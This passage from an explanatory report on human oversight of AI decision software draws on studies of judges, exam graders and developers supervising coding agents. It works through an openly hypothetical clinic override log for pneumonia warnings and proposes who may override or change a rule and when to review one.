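Making people answerable for decisions should encourage care, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. But it can also encourage them to choose whatever is easiest to defend. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual decisions.

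A recommendation can also make judges more willing to be lenient. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if something went wrong.

If a clinic investigates only the overrides that turn out badly, its clinicians will learn to agree with the software. The clinic should investigate a sample of accepted answers in the same way, and hold clinicians responsible for whether they considered the available evidence, not for how often they disagreed.

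### What overseers need

Gaube and colleagues list conditions that an organisation can check. Overseers need access to signs of a problem, and must be able to notice and interpret them. They also need the authority and skill to act, and an action they can carry out in the time available. The list comes from expert discussion, and nobody has yet shown that using it improves an organisation's decisions. It does help explain the hotline result, because if workers had seen only the score, they would not have met the first condition.

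Time is often what human overseers lack most. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had graded 82 exam answers. The participants had 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, then found that they couldn't finish and that the AI saved them no work.

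Participants said they needed to know exactly what their role was, understand the AI's strengths and weaknesses, contribute something meaningful, and discuss cases with others. Two groups designed screens without an "accept" button for each answer, because the button drew them back into grading. Others wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about. That would be a good use of their time, but they would see the AI's confident mistakes only if the selection also included some random cases. The workshops recorded what people wanted but didn't test whether the new designs helped them catch more errors.

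Software developers already oversee AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits on what it could do, agreeing a plan with it and dividing the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work and mostly checked the result afterwards.

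Many of the study's 17 participants took shortcuts to save time. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the output. Some trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject, so their oversight was weakest where their knowledge gap was largest. One developer said they had to trust the model on unfamiliar software libraries. Twelve of the participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, so other workplaces may differ.

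A clinic can expect similar shortcuts, so it should limit the number of cases it gives overseers, allow enough time for each, and send cases to someone who knows that kind of patient. It should also have clinicians judge some cases before they see the software's answer. This exercises skills that Gaube and colleagues warn reliance on AI can erode, and it provides the independent judgements needed to test what clinicians and the software each know.

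### Who may override and who may change a rule

Because a rule change reaches far more patients than an override, overriding should be easy and changing a rule slow. None of these studies tested a complete set of arrangements, but their results suggest something like this for the clinics:

| Action | Who may take it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Treat although the software says "no pneumonia" | The treating clinician | A one-line reason |
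| Dismiss a warning of pneumonia | The treating clinician, after a colleague's opinion if there is time | A reason and a check on the patient |
| Stop using the software | The senior clinician on duty | An investigation the same day |
| Propose a rule change | Anyone | A written reason and the relevant cases |
| Approve a rule change | A small group with a clinician from each affected site, without the proposer | Tests on new patients, then a trial |

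Dismissing a warning needs more care because a missed pneumonia does more harm than a false alarm. A second opinion needn't prevent justified overrides. The hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest-risk calls, and still dismissed about a third of them. But one clinician should remain clearly responsible for the decision. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that with two overseers, each might leave the job to the other.

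A clinic that buys its software may not be able to change a rule itself. It should agree in advance how quickly the supplier will respond to a proposed correction, and what clinicians should do in the meantime.

### An override log

For each override, the log should contain the software's version, inputs and answer, the clinician's decision and reason, and, once known, the outcome. The most useful question for the clinician is "What information about this patient did the software lack?" A clinician who can't answer may still be right, but the clinic will have nothing to base a rule on.

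Suppose the software warns of pneumonia in 400 patients at the walk-in clinic over six months. The clinic scans all of them, whatever the clinician decides, and finds that 160 of the warnings (40%) were false. Clinicians dismissed 100 of the 400 warnings, for these invented reasons:

| Reason in the log | Warnings dismissed | Clinician right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient always breathes fast because of a lung disease | 40 | 34 | 85% |
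| Breathing rate was wrong when counted again | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Patient looks well | 45 | 18 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 64 | 64% |

A clinician who dismissed warnings at random would be right 40% of the time, because 40% of the warnings are false. Dismissals with the reason "looks well" were right no more often than that, so giving this reason seems to be a habit. Dismissals for the other two reasons were right much more often, so those reasons probably reflect real knowledge.

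Clinicians can be right about most of their overrides and still do more harm than good. If a missed pneumonia is twice as bad as a false alarm, they must be right more than two-thirds of the time when they dismiss a warning. The 100 overrides fell slightly short of this, because they prevented 64 false alarms but caused 36 misses, which are as bad as 72 false alarms. Without the "looks well" overrides, clinicians would have prevented 46 false alarms and caused nine misses, a clear benefit.

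The clinic should respond to each reason differently. Its records don't include patients' usual breathing rates, so it should start recording them and consider a rule that uses them. The miscounts require better measurement but no new rule. Clinicians who rely on "looks well" should see these results. With only 45 cases, the true success rate of that reason could be from about 27% to 55%, so it may contain some information, but probably not enough to justify dismissing a warning.

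This comparison, like the earlier tests of who holds the missing knowledge, works only because the clinic also scanned the patients whose warnings clinicians dismissed. The log leaves out patients who never triggered a warning, so the clinic should follow up a random sample of them too.

The bail results are a reason to analyse overrides by clinician as well, but small samples are misleading. If ten clinicians each dismissed five warnings at random, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one would be right four or more times. The clinic should confirm an apparently good or bad record on later patients before acting on it.

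### When to review a rule

A count of overrides alone is a poor trigger for reviewing a rule, because 45 people with the same habit would set it off. The clinic could instead review a rule when clinicians have been right in at least eight of ten consecutive overrides that share a reason. If 40% of warnings are false, a worthless reason would have about a 1% chance of passing that test in any one set of ten. A reason that is right 85% of the time would pass about 82% of the time. A clinic that tracks many reasons will get more false alerts, but each one leads only to a review.

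Some signs call for an investigation the same day, without waiting for ten outcomes. These include a serious injury, a run of zeros like those in Allegheny County, and a sudden rise in overrides at one site, which may mean that a monitor is faulty or that the patients have changed. A sharp fall in overrides also deserves attention, because the software may have improved or clinicians may have stopped checking it. Planting a few errors would help to show which.

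Some rules will never set off any of these triggers, because few patients meet their conditions or everyone shares the same mistake. The clinic should therefore review every rule at a fixed interval, say once a year, and whenever it changes the software or starts treating a new group of patients. The reviewers should record their reasons even when they leave a rule unchanged, so that clinicians who keep overriding it know what evidence would change the decision.
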